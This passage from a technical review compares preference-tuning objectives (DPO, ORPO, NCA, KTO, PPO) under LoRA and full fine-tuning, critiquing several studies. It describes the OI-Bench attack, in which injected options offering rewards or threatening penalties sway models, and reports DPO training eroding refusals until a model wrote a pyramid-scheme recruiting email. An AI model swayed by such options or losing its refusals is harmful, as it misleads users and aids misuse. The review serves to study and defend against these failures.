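This ablation doesn't test ORPO, although the last version of each method, like ORPO, combines a reference-free comparison with an SFT term. ORPO averages log probabilities over tokens, which removes most of the effect of length, and it was designed for a pre-trained model. Chen and colleagues also don't report a separate hyperparameter search for the reference-free versions, and a $\beta$ that suits likelihood ratios may not suit raw likelihoods. For NCA, the result is a good reason to keep the reference model, particularly with adapters.

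### ORPO, DPO and KTO for mental-health classification

*From Baselines to Preferences* (Arcan, 2026) compares DPO, ORPO and KTO with both LoRA and QLoRA. The task is to assign the speaker in an interview excerpt one of four labels, based on signs of anxiety and depression. The interviews come from DAIC-WOZ, a set of 189 conversations between volunteers and a virtual interviewer that a person controls remotely. Arcan derived the anxiety and depression labels during preprocessing, so they are not the corpus's own clinical labels.

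The main measure is macro-F1. An F1 score combines precision (how many of the cases that the model assigns to a class belong there) with recall (how many of that class's cases it finds). Macro-F1 is the plain average over the four classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The study reports four runs for each combination, apparently one for each length of text that the model could see at a time. It repeated them with rebalanced training data, to reduce the effect of unequal class sizes:

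| Method | Adapter | Original data: mean | Original data: best | Rebalanced: mean | Rebalanced: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | LoRA | 0.196 | 0.247 | 0.213 | 0.249 |
| DPO | QLoRA | 0.190 | 0.217 | 0.295 | 0.349 |
| ORPO | LoRA | 0.271 | 0.318 | 0.329 | 0.380 |
| ORPO | QLoRA | 0.282 | 0.317 | 0.304 | 0.362 |
| KTO | Either | 0.119 | 0.120 | 0.119 | 0.120 |

ORPO has the highest mean in every column, and Arcan calls it the most reliable preference method in the benchmark. Its lead over DPO is large on the original data but nearly disappears under QLoRA after rebalancing, where the means differ by 0.009.

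Rebalancing the data had inconsistent effects. It raised DPO's mean by 0.104 under QLoRA but only by 0.017 under LoRA, while ORPO gained more under LoRA. Storing the base model at lower precision shouldn't make DPO so much more responsive to balanced data, so some of these differences probably come from unstable training. The spread between runs also suggests this.

#### What a constant answer would score

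KTO's scores look like those of a model that gives the same answer every time. Its best run had a macro-recall of exactly 0.25, which a classifier gets when it finds every case of one class and none of the other three. Its separate scores for anxiety and depression fit a model that always answers "neither". So KTO failed to train here, and its last place gives little information about the objective.

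If the four labels are the combinations of anxiety and depression, KTO's figures imply that about 59% of the test items have both, 32% have neither, 7% have only anxiety and 2% have only depression. A model that always answered "both" would then score about 0.19. DPO's means on the original data were 0.196 and 0.190, so on average it did hardly better than that.

Two of the classes are so small that macro-F1 depends heavily on a few cases. Rebalancing raised ORPO's best score by 0.062, and an F1 of 0.25 on the rarest class, which may contain only two or three people, would be enough to produce that gain.

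#### Distance from SFT and older classifiers

Arcan also trained SFT models with adapters and two kinds of conventional classifier. XGBoost builds decision trees from word frequencies, and BERT is a much smaller language model from 2018 that is still common in classification. The table gives the best run of each. Weighted-F1 counts classes in proportion to their size, and the last two columns give macro-F1 for anxiety and depression as separate yes-or-no questions:

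| Model | Macro-F1, four classes | Weighted-F1, four classes | Anxiety | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.338 | 0.648 | 0.701 | 0.645 |
| BERT, tuned | 0.352 | 0.664 | 0.720 | 0.704 |
| SFT with LoRA | 0.334 | 0.630 | 0.698 | 0.669 |
| SFT with QLoRA | 0.340 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| DPO, rebalanced | 0.349 | 0.537 | 0.598 | 0.593 |
| ORPO, original data | 0.318 | 0.604 | 0.644 | 0.670 |
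| ORPO, rebalanced | 0.380 | 0.597 | 0.637 | 0.653 |

Rebalanced ORPO has a higher macro-F1 than BERT and QLoRA SFT but does worse than both on every other metric. Its lead on macro-F1 depends on taking the best run. When macro-F1 is averaged over the four text lengths that the methods share, tuned BERT scores 0.337 and rebalanced ORPO with LoRA scores 0.329.

The comparison with SFT has another flaw, since Arcan rebalanced the data only for the preference methods. On the original data, ORPO's best runs scored slightly below SFT's. SFT might have improved as much as ORPO did if it had also been trained on rebalanced data.

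ORPO's advantage over DPO may have the same cause. If the chosen response is the correct label, ORPO's SFT term amounts to ordinary training on the correct labels, which already worked fairly well. DPO lacks that term and can make the correct label less likely.

#### Shared participants

The training and test sets probably contain the same people. Both list 97 people with signs of anxiety and 89 with signs of depression, and the percentages beside these counts imply 142 people in each set. The corpus has only 189 interviews, so the sets must have at least 95 people in common. The average text is also three times as long in the training set as in the test set, as expected if Arcan used three quarters of each interview for training and the rest for testing, though the paper doesn't state how the interviews were split.

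If people do appear in both sets, a model could identify someone from details such as a job or a family problem and reproduce that person's label. This would inflate every method's scores, possibly by different amounts. The paper also doesn't name the language model behind the adapters. The study is therefore weak evidence about which objective to choose, though it does show how badly DPO and KTO can go wrong on short answers.

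### Five objectives with LoRA and with full fine-tuning

Testing whether LoRA changes the ranking of the methods requires training them with and without it on the same data. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) does this for DPO, SimPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO.

Their models talk with people in distress. At each turn, the model picks one of eight strategies, such as validating an emotion or offering a different perspective, then writes a reply. The team started with 100 existing dialogues and used a tree search to explore alternative strategies and replies, which GPT-4o-mini wrote. Another model scored the results. High-scoring turns became chosen responses, and low-scoring turns became rejected ones. This produced 423 dialogues.

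Human evaluators checked 100 of the pairs. They preferred the chosen reply's strategy in 61% of cases and the rejected one's in 15%. The labels were less reliable on empathy, where evaluators preferred the chosen reply in 46% of cases and the rejected one in 33%.

The table gives macro-F1 for the choice of strategy, multiplied by 100. All three starting models had already been through chat training, so ORPO wasn't doing single-stage training here:

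| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: LoRA | Llama 3.1 8B: full | Qwen2.5 7B: LoRA | Qwen2.5 7B: full | Gemma 2 9B: LoRA | Gemma 2 9B: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.79 | 29.79 | 19.84 | 19.84 | 31.31 | 31.31 |
| SFT | 31.25 | 30.28 | 21.54 | 21.73 | 31.40 | 32.52 |
| DPO | 34.51 | 33.11 | 23.16 | 28.78 | 35.77 | 35.61 |
| SimPO | 33.43 | 29.12 | 25.91 | 23.51 | 34.95 | 26.67 |
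| IPO | 33.00 | 35.48 | 22.71 | 25.10 | 34.16 | 32.02 |
| KTO | 32.80 | 32.60 | 22.91 | 25.56 | 35.89 | 39.73 |
| ORPO | 31.50 | 30.46 | 22.49 | 22.20 | 32.35 | 34.80 |

The ranking changes between LoRA and full fine-tuning, mostly because of SimPO. Averaged over the three models, SimPO ranks first of the five preference methods with LoRA, at 31.4, and last with full fine-tuning, at 26.4. DPO is much steadier and ranks first or second in all six columns.

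With LoRA, ORPO ranked last of the five methods on every model. With full fine-tuning, it ranked fourth, fifth and third on the three models. It did better on some of the study's other measures. For example, on Llama with full fine-tuning, its replies had the highest ROUGE-L similarity to the reference replies, at 26.06 compared with 24.24 for DPO, but this advantage disappeared with LoRA.

Zhao, Sui and colleagues' table shows that, with full fine-tuning, SimPO had a lower macro-F1 than SFT on Llama, and both SimPO and IPO did on Gemma. These scores contradict their statement that all the preference methods outperformed SFT.

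#### Why the ranking may have changed

The two sets of runs differ in more than the use of LoRA. The Qwen runs with LoRA used one epoch and a batch size of 128, while those with full fine-tuning used three epochs and a batch size of 32. The LoRA runs therefore had a twelfth as many updates, which could easily explain why DPO scored 5.6 points lower with LoRA. For Gemma, the LoRA runs had twelve times as many updates as the full fine-tuning runs.

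Only the Llama runs had the same number of epochs and the same batch size, but the team still chose different settings for each method. DPO used $\beta = 0.7$ with full fine-tuning and $0.01$ with LoRA. This 70-fold difference alters how far DPO moves the model from the reference model, so the Llama results can't isolate the effect of the adapter either.

The LoRA learning rates are another problem. They ranged from $5\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, about the same as for full fine-tuning. If the tenfold rule holds for preference losses, most of the adapters were undertrained. ORPO may have been affected most, because the team used DPO's learning rate for every method, while Hong and colleagues had trained ORPO at a peak rate at least eight times as high, even with full fine-tuning.

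ORPO's LoRA scores are only 0.3 to 1.0 points above SFT's, which is consistent with weak training. On Gemma, another reason for the small gap is that the settings list ORPO's "beta" as 0.02. This is probably the penalty weight $\lambda$, and at that value ORPO is almost pure SFT.

The results don't support the idea that ORPO needs a larger adapter than DPO. Averaged over the three models, ORPO scored 0.4 points lower with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, while DPO scored 1.4 points lower. But the unequal settings make this a poor test of adapter capacity, and these chat models had much less to learn than a base model would.

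#### The choice of rejected responses

A smaller experiment in the same study suggests that the data mattered about as much as the objective. The team replaced the low-scoring rejected replies with ones that followed a randomly chosen strategy, then trained with DPO and LoRA at the same settings. Macro-F1 fell from 34.51 to 31.79 on Llama, from 23.16 to 22.89 on Qwen and from 35.77 to 29.86 on Gemma.

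The average drop was 3.0 points, while the best and worst of the five objectives were 2.7 points apart on average with LoRA. Someone with a limited budget might gain more from finding informative rejected responses than from trying another objective.

### DPO and PPO with adapters

The only comparison here that includes PPO is in *OI-Bench* (Liou, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether language models can ignore a misleading option added to a multiple-choice question. The added option is unrelated to the question. For example, it might offer a reward for choosing it or threaten a score of zero for choosing anything else.

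They trained Qwen3-8B with DPO and with PPO to resist such options. Both methods used LoRA on the attention and MLP layers, and each ran on a single 48 GB RTX A6000 GPU. PPO can therefore train an 8-billion-parameter model on one such card with LoRA adapters, at least when a separate judge model provides the rewards, as it did here.

The attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong when the misleading option appears. The last three columns give the accuracy with that option present, calculated from the paper's figures. HelpSteer2 tests the choice between two responses, and ToolE tests the choice of a software tool:

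| Model | Attack success (%): OI-Bench | HelpSteer2 | ToolE | Accuracy under attack (%): OI-Bench | HelpSteer2 | ToolE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3 | 17.8 | 13.0 | 73.6 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| With DPO | 15.4 | 12.2 | 8.7 | 76.0 | 70.4 | 67.2 |
| With PPO | 14.3 | 10.3 | 4.7 | 77.0 | 68.1 | 70.4 |

DPO and PPO both helped on all three tests, including the two whose questions were not used in training. A system prompt warning the model about misleading options made the attacks more successful, as did switching to a version of the model with additional safety training. PPO had the lowest attack success rate throughout, but DPO was more accurate under attack on HelpSteer2, and the two were close in accuracy on OI-Bench.

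The scoring is a strength of this study because a program checks the selected option. The training methods are harder to compare because DPO and PPO learned from different responses and feedback. DPO used about 7,300 preferred and 7,300 dispreferred responses sampled from nine models, and most of them probably didn't come from Qwen3-8B. PPO used fresh responses from Qwen3-8B, which the judge model graded on a four-point scale. As in the comparisons by Xu and colleagues, PPO's advantage could come from the fresh responses or the more detailed feedback.

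The adapters also differed. DPO used rank 64 and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, while PPO used rank 16 and $5\times10^{-6}$. The constant that scales the adapter's correction, $s$, was 0.25 for DPO and 2 for PPO. These mismatches make it harder to attribute the difference in results to PPO itself, though they mattered little for Liou and colleagues' aim of finding a practical defence.

### ORPO's changing rank

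ORPO was the best preference method in Arcan's study but the worst with LoRA in the emotional-support study. In Lahlou and colleagues' LoRA experiment on mathematics, it did worse than DPO. These results are easier to reconcile when ORPO is compared with SFT. It matched SFT on mathematics, scored up to a point higher on emotional support, and one or two points lower on Arcan's original data.

DPO's results varied far more than ORPO's. DPO beat SFT by 3.5 points on mathematics and by 1.6 to 4.4 points on emotional support with LoRA, but scored about 9 to 12 points below SFT in Arcan's best runs on the original data. ORPO's rank has therefore depended largely on whether DPO succeeded. With adapters, ORPO has so far behaved like a slightly modified SFT, so it is a fairly safe choice but has not added much.

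That pattern may reflect the settings more than the method. The learning rates were very low in two of the three studies. None of the three used ORPO as intended, as a single stage from a pre-trained model that could be compared with SFT followed by DPO.

NCA's position relative to ORPO is harder to judge, because none of the experiments in the table trained both:

| Study | Model | Data | Adapter | Methods | Repeated seeds | Tuning | Result |
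|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Mistral 7B after SFT | UltraFeedback | QLoRA, rank 16 | NCA, InfoNCA, IPO, KTO; DPO probably from a released model | None reported | Eight values of $\beta$ and five of $\alpha$ for NCA and InfoNCA; five of $\beta$ for IPO and KTO | NCA level with DPO on pairs, slightly better with four responses |
| Lahlou and colleagues | Falcon2-11B after SFT | GSM8K with digit errors | LoRA, rank 64 | DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO | None reported | Six values of $\lambda$ and three learning rates for ORPO | DPO 3.5 points above SFT; ORPO level with SFT |
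| Arcan | Not named | DAIC-WOZ interviews | LoRA and QLoRA | DPO, ORPO, KTO | Four runs, apparently with different text lengths | Original and rebalanced data | ORPO ahead of DPO; KTO failed to train |
| Zhao, Sui and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B | Emotional-support dialogues | LoRA and full fine-tuning | DPO, SimPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO | None reported | Method-specific settings for each model; shared learning rate | Ranking changes with LoRA; DPO steady, ORPO last with LoRA |
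| Liou and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Responses to misleading options | LoRA, rank 64 for DPO and 16 for PPO | DPO, PPO | None reported | One configuration for each method | PPO resists attacks better; accuracy under attack mixed |

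## Where reliability is unproven

The same training run can raise a model's score on a chat benchmark and make it start complying with requests it used to refuse. Researchers have looked for this kind of damage mainly in models trained with DPO. ORPO and NCA have different losses, so those results may not apply to them. In several cases, the best guide is to work out what each loss would do with the same data.

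### Training a model to refuse

Razin and colleagues found the most serious failure when they used DPO to make two chat models better at refusing unsafe requests. For each request in SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, they sampled two responses from the model itself. They used a judge model to identify refusals, ranked refusals above non-refusals, and broke ties with a reward model.

DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell similarly on test prompts. The Llama model declined to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme before training, but wrote one afterwards. The training rewarded only refusing, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop. IPO caused the same problem. The paper's main text doesn't specify whether the training updated adapters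 or all the weights.

The cause was likelihood displacement. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO had to make one refusal less likely than a similar one. The same thing happens with single words. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

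DPO moves the model's hidden vector along the difference between the two words' vectors. In Gemma-2B, hardly any of that difference favours "No", since its component along the "No" vector has a length of 0.16, compared with 3.14 for the component at right angles.

The similarity score that Razin and colleagues use to predict displacement in longer responses is called centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). If $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden vectors along the chosen response and $H_l$ the sum along the rejected one, the score is

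$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

Longer rejected responses tend to raise the score, so the team used a length-normalised version to filter the refusal data. They compared this filter with an added SFT term and with SORRY-Bench's own responses, which came from a range of models and had human labels. The last two columns give the average change in the log-likelihood of chosen responses, in nats:

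| Training | Refusal rate | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fell sharply | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with an SFT term | Did not fall | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on SORRY-Bench's responses | Did not fall | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on the 5% least similar pairs | Rose more than with the SFT term | −45.7 | −27.7 |

The filter worked about equally well when it kept up to 15% of the pairs, but the refusal rate fell again when it kept more. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have high scores, so the filter mostly kept pairs with one of each. Someone who already has refusal labels could remove many of the risky pairs without computing any hidden vectors.

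### Why a falling likelihood can be harmless

With the filtered data, the chosen refusals became much less likely even though the model refused more often. This can happen because the refusal rate is the total probability of all possible refusals. A 20-token refusal with an average log probability of −0.5 per token has a probability of $e^{-10}$, or 0.0045%. That exact wording could disappear without visibly changing the refusal rate if its probability goes to other refusals, but the shift is harmful if the probability goes to compliance.

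There is also a more general reason to expect the likelihood of chosen responses to fall. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that users of DPO often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first. Those responses then resemble samples from the reference model $\mu$, for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \le 0$$

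Any change to the model lowers this average. Suppose the reference model writes answers A and B equally often, and the chosen responses are also half A and half B. If training raises A to 80% and lowers B to 20%, the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses falls by 0.22, even if A is the better answer.

Rafailov and colleagues tested this by training models to summarise Reddit posts. As the likelihood of held-out chosen responses fell, the summaries at first improved, and they got worse only after the likelihood had fallen past a certain point. The likelihood of chosen responses alone is therefore a poor measure of quality.

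The inequality also limits NCA, which has a positive target for every chosen response. If the chosen responses are typical of the reference model, their average implicit reward on new data can't be positive, though it could still rise on the training data if the model memorises particular responses. This is another reason to use NCA mainly on data that are better than the model's own answers.

### What displacement might do under ORPO and NCA

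Razin and colleagues trained only with DPO and IPO in these experiments and left several other methods, apparently including ORPO, to future work. Their result with an added SFT term is encouraging for ORPO, which always includes one. But the protection depends on the weight of the penalty, since chosen responses became less likely in Hong and colleagues' Mistral run at $\lambda = 1$. ORPO with a small $\lambda$ should be safer in this respect but learn less from the comparison.

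For NCA, the floor on the average chosen reward limits the damage as long as the average loss has improved. At $\beta = 0.1$, it allows a fall of at most 8.5 nats, which rules out a 48-nat fall like the Llama model's. At $\beta = 0.01$, the value Chen and colleagues used for chat, the limit is 85 nats, which would not rule out such a fall. Even 8.5 nats is a lot for a short refusal, since it averages about 0.4 nats per token over 20 tokens.

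### Over-optimisation without a reward model

PPO can push a model so far towards high reward-model scores that its answers get worse. Direct methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found a similar pattern in DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC's loss falls to zero once the gap between the preferred and rejected responses reaches a set size. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of $\beta$, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. They don't state in the main text whether they used adapters, and they didn't test ORPO or NCA.

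With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the model moved away from the reference model. The 6.9-billion-parameter models trained with a low $\beta$ did best a quarter of the way through a single epoch and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO was more resistant to this decline, and at the largest size its win rate fell little or not at all.

The results fit a formula from earlier work on RLHF with reward models. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, the score is

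$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. At $e$ times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence, the formula gives no gain at all over the starting model. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the experiment supports the hump shape more than this exact formula.

The usual training metrics don't show when the peak has passed. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly each had little or no relation to the win rate. This casts some doubt on choosing a checkpoint by its held-out loss, as Hong and colleagues did for DPO and ORPO. Comparing answers from several checkpoints would be safer.

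#### Responses outside the data

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little a preference dataset specifies. If a dataset contains the same two responses twice, with opposite labels, the DPO loss is lowest whenever their implicit rewards are equal, whatever their level. For example, if the reference model gives each response a probability of 0.5, the loss is lowest both for a model that keeps those probabilities and for one that gives each response 0.05 and the remaining 0.9 to a response that isn't in the data.

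ORPO and NCA both rule out the second model, as they did in Xu and colleagues' three-response example. ORPO's penalty is lowest when the two responses are equally likely, and its SFT term pushes both up, so the best solution gives each a probability of 0.5. Under NCA, adding the losses for the two labels leaves $-\log\sigma(r)-\log\sigma(-r)$ for each response. This is lowest at $r = 0$, where both responses keep their probabilities under the reference model.

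Neither example accounts for overfitting or for the fact that responses share weights in a real model. ORPO keeps raising the probability of the chosen responses for as long as training continues, so training for many epochs on a small dataset could make a model reproduce those responses' faults.

#### PPO's weakness and DPO's

PPO makes a bad response more common whenever the reward model overrates it. A reward model can learn a misleading pattern from its training data, such as a preference for length, and apply it everywhere. The KL penalty reduces this problem but, as Rafailov and colleagues note, hasn't prevented it.

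DPO on a fixed dataset gets no feedback on new responses. It therefore avoids optimizing for a reward model's mistakes on them, but nothing in the loss corrects a shift in probability toward a bad response outside the dataset. With PPO, developers can at least collect the new responses, have people judge them and retrain the reward model. DPO users can also collect and label new responses between rounds of training, though this makes the method less simple.

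Rafailov and colleagues did not train PPO models, so their results don't show which approach's models deteriorate more at the same distance from the reference model.

### Length bias

DPO models tend to write longer answers as training continues, even after the answers have stopped improving. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of a model's own answers predicted the implicit reward, which is the log ratio between the trained and reference models. Length was a better predictor for smaller models and for models that had to stay closer to the reference. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features of the data, such as length.

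In a test with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, penalising length during training improved length-corrected win rates, but the model still over-optimised, perhaps more than it did without the penalty.

For ORPO, the clearest evidence on length comes from Alfano and colleagues, who trained Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on two small preference datasets. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judged the answers against GPT-4's on the AlpacaEval prompts. The table gives win rates with and without a correction for length:

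| Model and data | ORPO (%) | ORPO, corrected (%) | DPO (%) | DPO, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, dpo-mix-7k | 27.4 | 21.5 | 30.7 | 31.0 |
| Gemma 7B, capybara-7k | 28.2 | 24.2 | 37.9 | 32.8 |
| Mistral 7B, dpo-mix-7k | 28.0 | 21.1 | 32.8 | 29.5 |

The length correction lowered ORPO's win rate by 5.6 points on average and DPO's by 2.7, which suggests that more of ORPO's wins depended on long answers. Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern with Mistral Instruct. But the pattern doesn't hold for every ORPO model, because the correction raised Mistral-ORPO-beta's score. The data and the length of training probably matter as much as the method. Alfano and colleagues ran ORPO for four epochs, while Mistral-ORPO-beta was trained for only one.

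Length bias can also distort comparisons between methods. In the first row of the table, ORPO trails DPO by 3.3 points without the length correction and by 9.5 points with it.

### Sensitivity to settings

Chen and colleagues saw DPO collapse, but not NCA, in a hyperparameter search that used QLoRA on UltraFeedback. The search covered eight values of $\beta$ from 0.0003 to 1 and five values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 3.33. MT-Bench scores depended more on $\beta$ than on $\alpha$. DPO could fail badly when the model moved far from the SFT model, while NCA tolerated larger movements.

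This is direct evidence about NCA with adapters, and it matters to people who can't run a long search. One limitation is that Chen and colleagues don't report repeated runs, which are important because they write that DPO may collapse "randomly". If a setting fails in one run out of five, you usually won't see the failure in a single run, and NCA could have such settings too.

The losses also give little reason to expect an advantage for NCA at the smallest $\beta$. NCA's target for a chosen response is a rise of $\ln 2/\beta$ in log-likelihood. This is 0.69 nats at $\beta = 1$ but 2,310 nats at $\beta = 0.0003$, which is out of reach for nearly any response. The gradients of NCA and DPO at that $\beta$ point in almost the same direction and differ mainly in size until log-likelihoods have moved by hundreds of nats. Adam largely removes differences in size, so the two methods should behave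 alike. NCA's targets can steady training only at larger values of $\beta$.

ORPO has $\lambda$ rather than a $\beta$ of this kind, and researchers have preferred $\lambda$ values from 0.1 to 1 for different models and tests. The NCA experiment does not measure how sharply ORPO's results change between those values.

### Noisy labels and repeated runs

Preference labels are often wrong or at least disputed. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which would imply an error rate of about 16% if each labeller picked the worse response independently and with the same probability.

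In theory, such errors should weaken the training without reversing it. If people label similar pairs many times and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong, the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by $\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 0.85 for an error rate of 30%. NCA produces the same gap but also fixes the level of each reward, at $\ln(2(1-\varepsilon))$ for the better response and $\ln(2\varepsilon)$ for the worse one, or +0.34 and −0.51 at 30%. In practice each pair usually has only one label, so a large model may memorise the wrong labels.

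The experiment by Alfano and colleagues with a robot learning to walk without one leg, in which ORPO held up better than DPO when 30% of the labels were wrong, also included repeated runs and poor-quality data. They trained 25 agents for each method and dataset and tuned the settings each time. In the mixed-quality dataset, about a quarter of the pairs contained two examples of the old way of walking, so even the chosen example was poor. The table gives the average reward, with standard errors in brackets:

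| Data | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 3,287 (62) | 3,528 (58) | 3,087 (322) |
| 10% of labels flipped | 2,733 (45) | 3,082 (80) | 2,841 (50) |
| 30% of labels flipped | 2,049 (33) | 1,519 (140) | 1,953 (37) |
| Mixed quality | 2,344 (40) | 2,766 (89) | 2,500 (71) |

DPO scored higher than ORPO when 10% of the labels were flipped and lower when 30% were, and both differences are well outside the standard errors. The robot scored 1,700 before this training, so with 30% of the labels flipped, DPO slightly lowered its score on average, while ORPO still raised it a little.

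ORPO's results with correct labels varied widely. Its standard error of 322 over 25 agents implies a standard deviation of about 1,600, compared with 290 for DPO. A few ORPO agents probably failed altogether, and a single run could have made ORPO look much better or worse than its average. DPO's 441-point lead is only about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference, so it could be due to chance.

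The mixed-quality result shows a weakness of ORPO's SFT term, which trains the model to imitate the chosen example even when both examples are bad. ORPO still beat plain SFT on this dataset, so the comparison between chosen and rejected examples helped, but DPO gained more from it.

The experiment didn't include adapters or NCA, and the point at which ORPO overtakes DPO could be quite different for a language model. Its results are still a good reason to repeat runs and check label quality before choosing a method.

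### Variety among answers

ORPO may make a model's answers to the same question more alike than DPO does. Hong and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.891 with ORPO and 0.801 with DPO for Phi-2, but the gap was much smaller for Llama-2 (0.901 and 0.889).

(The formula printed in the paper would give 0.25 for a set of identical answers, so it can't be the one that produced these figures. They look like ordinary averages.)

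Hong and colleagues suggest that ORPO puts more probability on the desired tokens, while DPO spreads it more evenly. Their table doesn't include SFT alone, so it can't separate the effect of the odds-ratio penalty from that of repeatedly imitating the chosen responses. ORPO could also run for up to ten epochs in these experiments, and longer imitation would probably make a model's answers less varied.

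Similar answers are fine for a user who wants one reliable reply, but they are a disadvantage when a user samples many solutions and keeps the best. They also hinder later GRPO training, because nearly identical answers tend to get the same reward, which leaves the model nothing to learn from.

Chen and colleagues describe $\alpha$ in NCA as a trade-off between diversity and quality, because a small $\alpha$ concentrates the weight on the best response. Their main tests measure chat quality and reasoning, not how much diversity is lost at the default $\alpha$ of 0.01. This is worth checking because the NCA model tends to stay close to the chosen responses.

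### Safety after ORPO or NCA training

Researchers found the fall in refusals with DPO and IPO, but for ORPO and NCA it is a risk to test for. Hong and colleagues' main results cover instruction following and conversation, and Chen and colleagues' cover conversation, reasoning, mathematics and code. A model could do well on all of these while becoming easier to misuse.

ORPO's results on HH-RLHF are the closest to a safety test, since part of that dataset concerns harmful responses. But the win rates come from a reward model's scores and combine the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, so they can't be turned into a refusal rate. Hong and colleagues list more varied domains and data quality as future work, so their results don't show how the models behave on requests unlike those in UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF.

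ORPO and NCA risk teaching a model to comply with dangerous requests when both responses in a pair comply. ORPO's SFT term directly trains the model to give the less bad response, and NCA sets a positive target for it. DPO carries less of this risk because it only has to separate the two responses. But when Razin and colleagues trained with DPO only on pairs where neither response was a refusal, refusal rates fell about as much as they had on the full dataset. Removing such pairs before training is a sensible precaution with any of the three methods.

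LoRA doesn't remove the cause of displacement, because the explanation depends on training changing the model's hidden vectors, and adapters change them too. Because the base weights are frozen, the user can recover the original model by switching the adapter off, but with the adapter on, the model may comply with requests that the original refused. A low rank might limit the damage, or it might force more requests to share the same change, and the loss alone isn't enough to tell which.

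A useful experiment would train copies of the same chat model with DPO, ORPO and NCA, each with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. All six combinations would use the same refusal data and be run several times. The tests should include unsafe requests from outside the training set and harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on unsafe requests alone. Razin and colleagues trained only for refusal, so even their successful remedies don't show that the models remained helpful.
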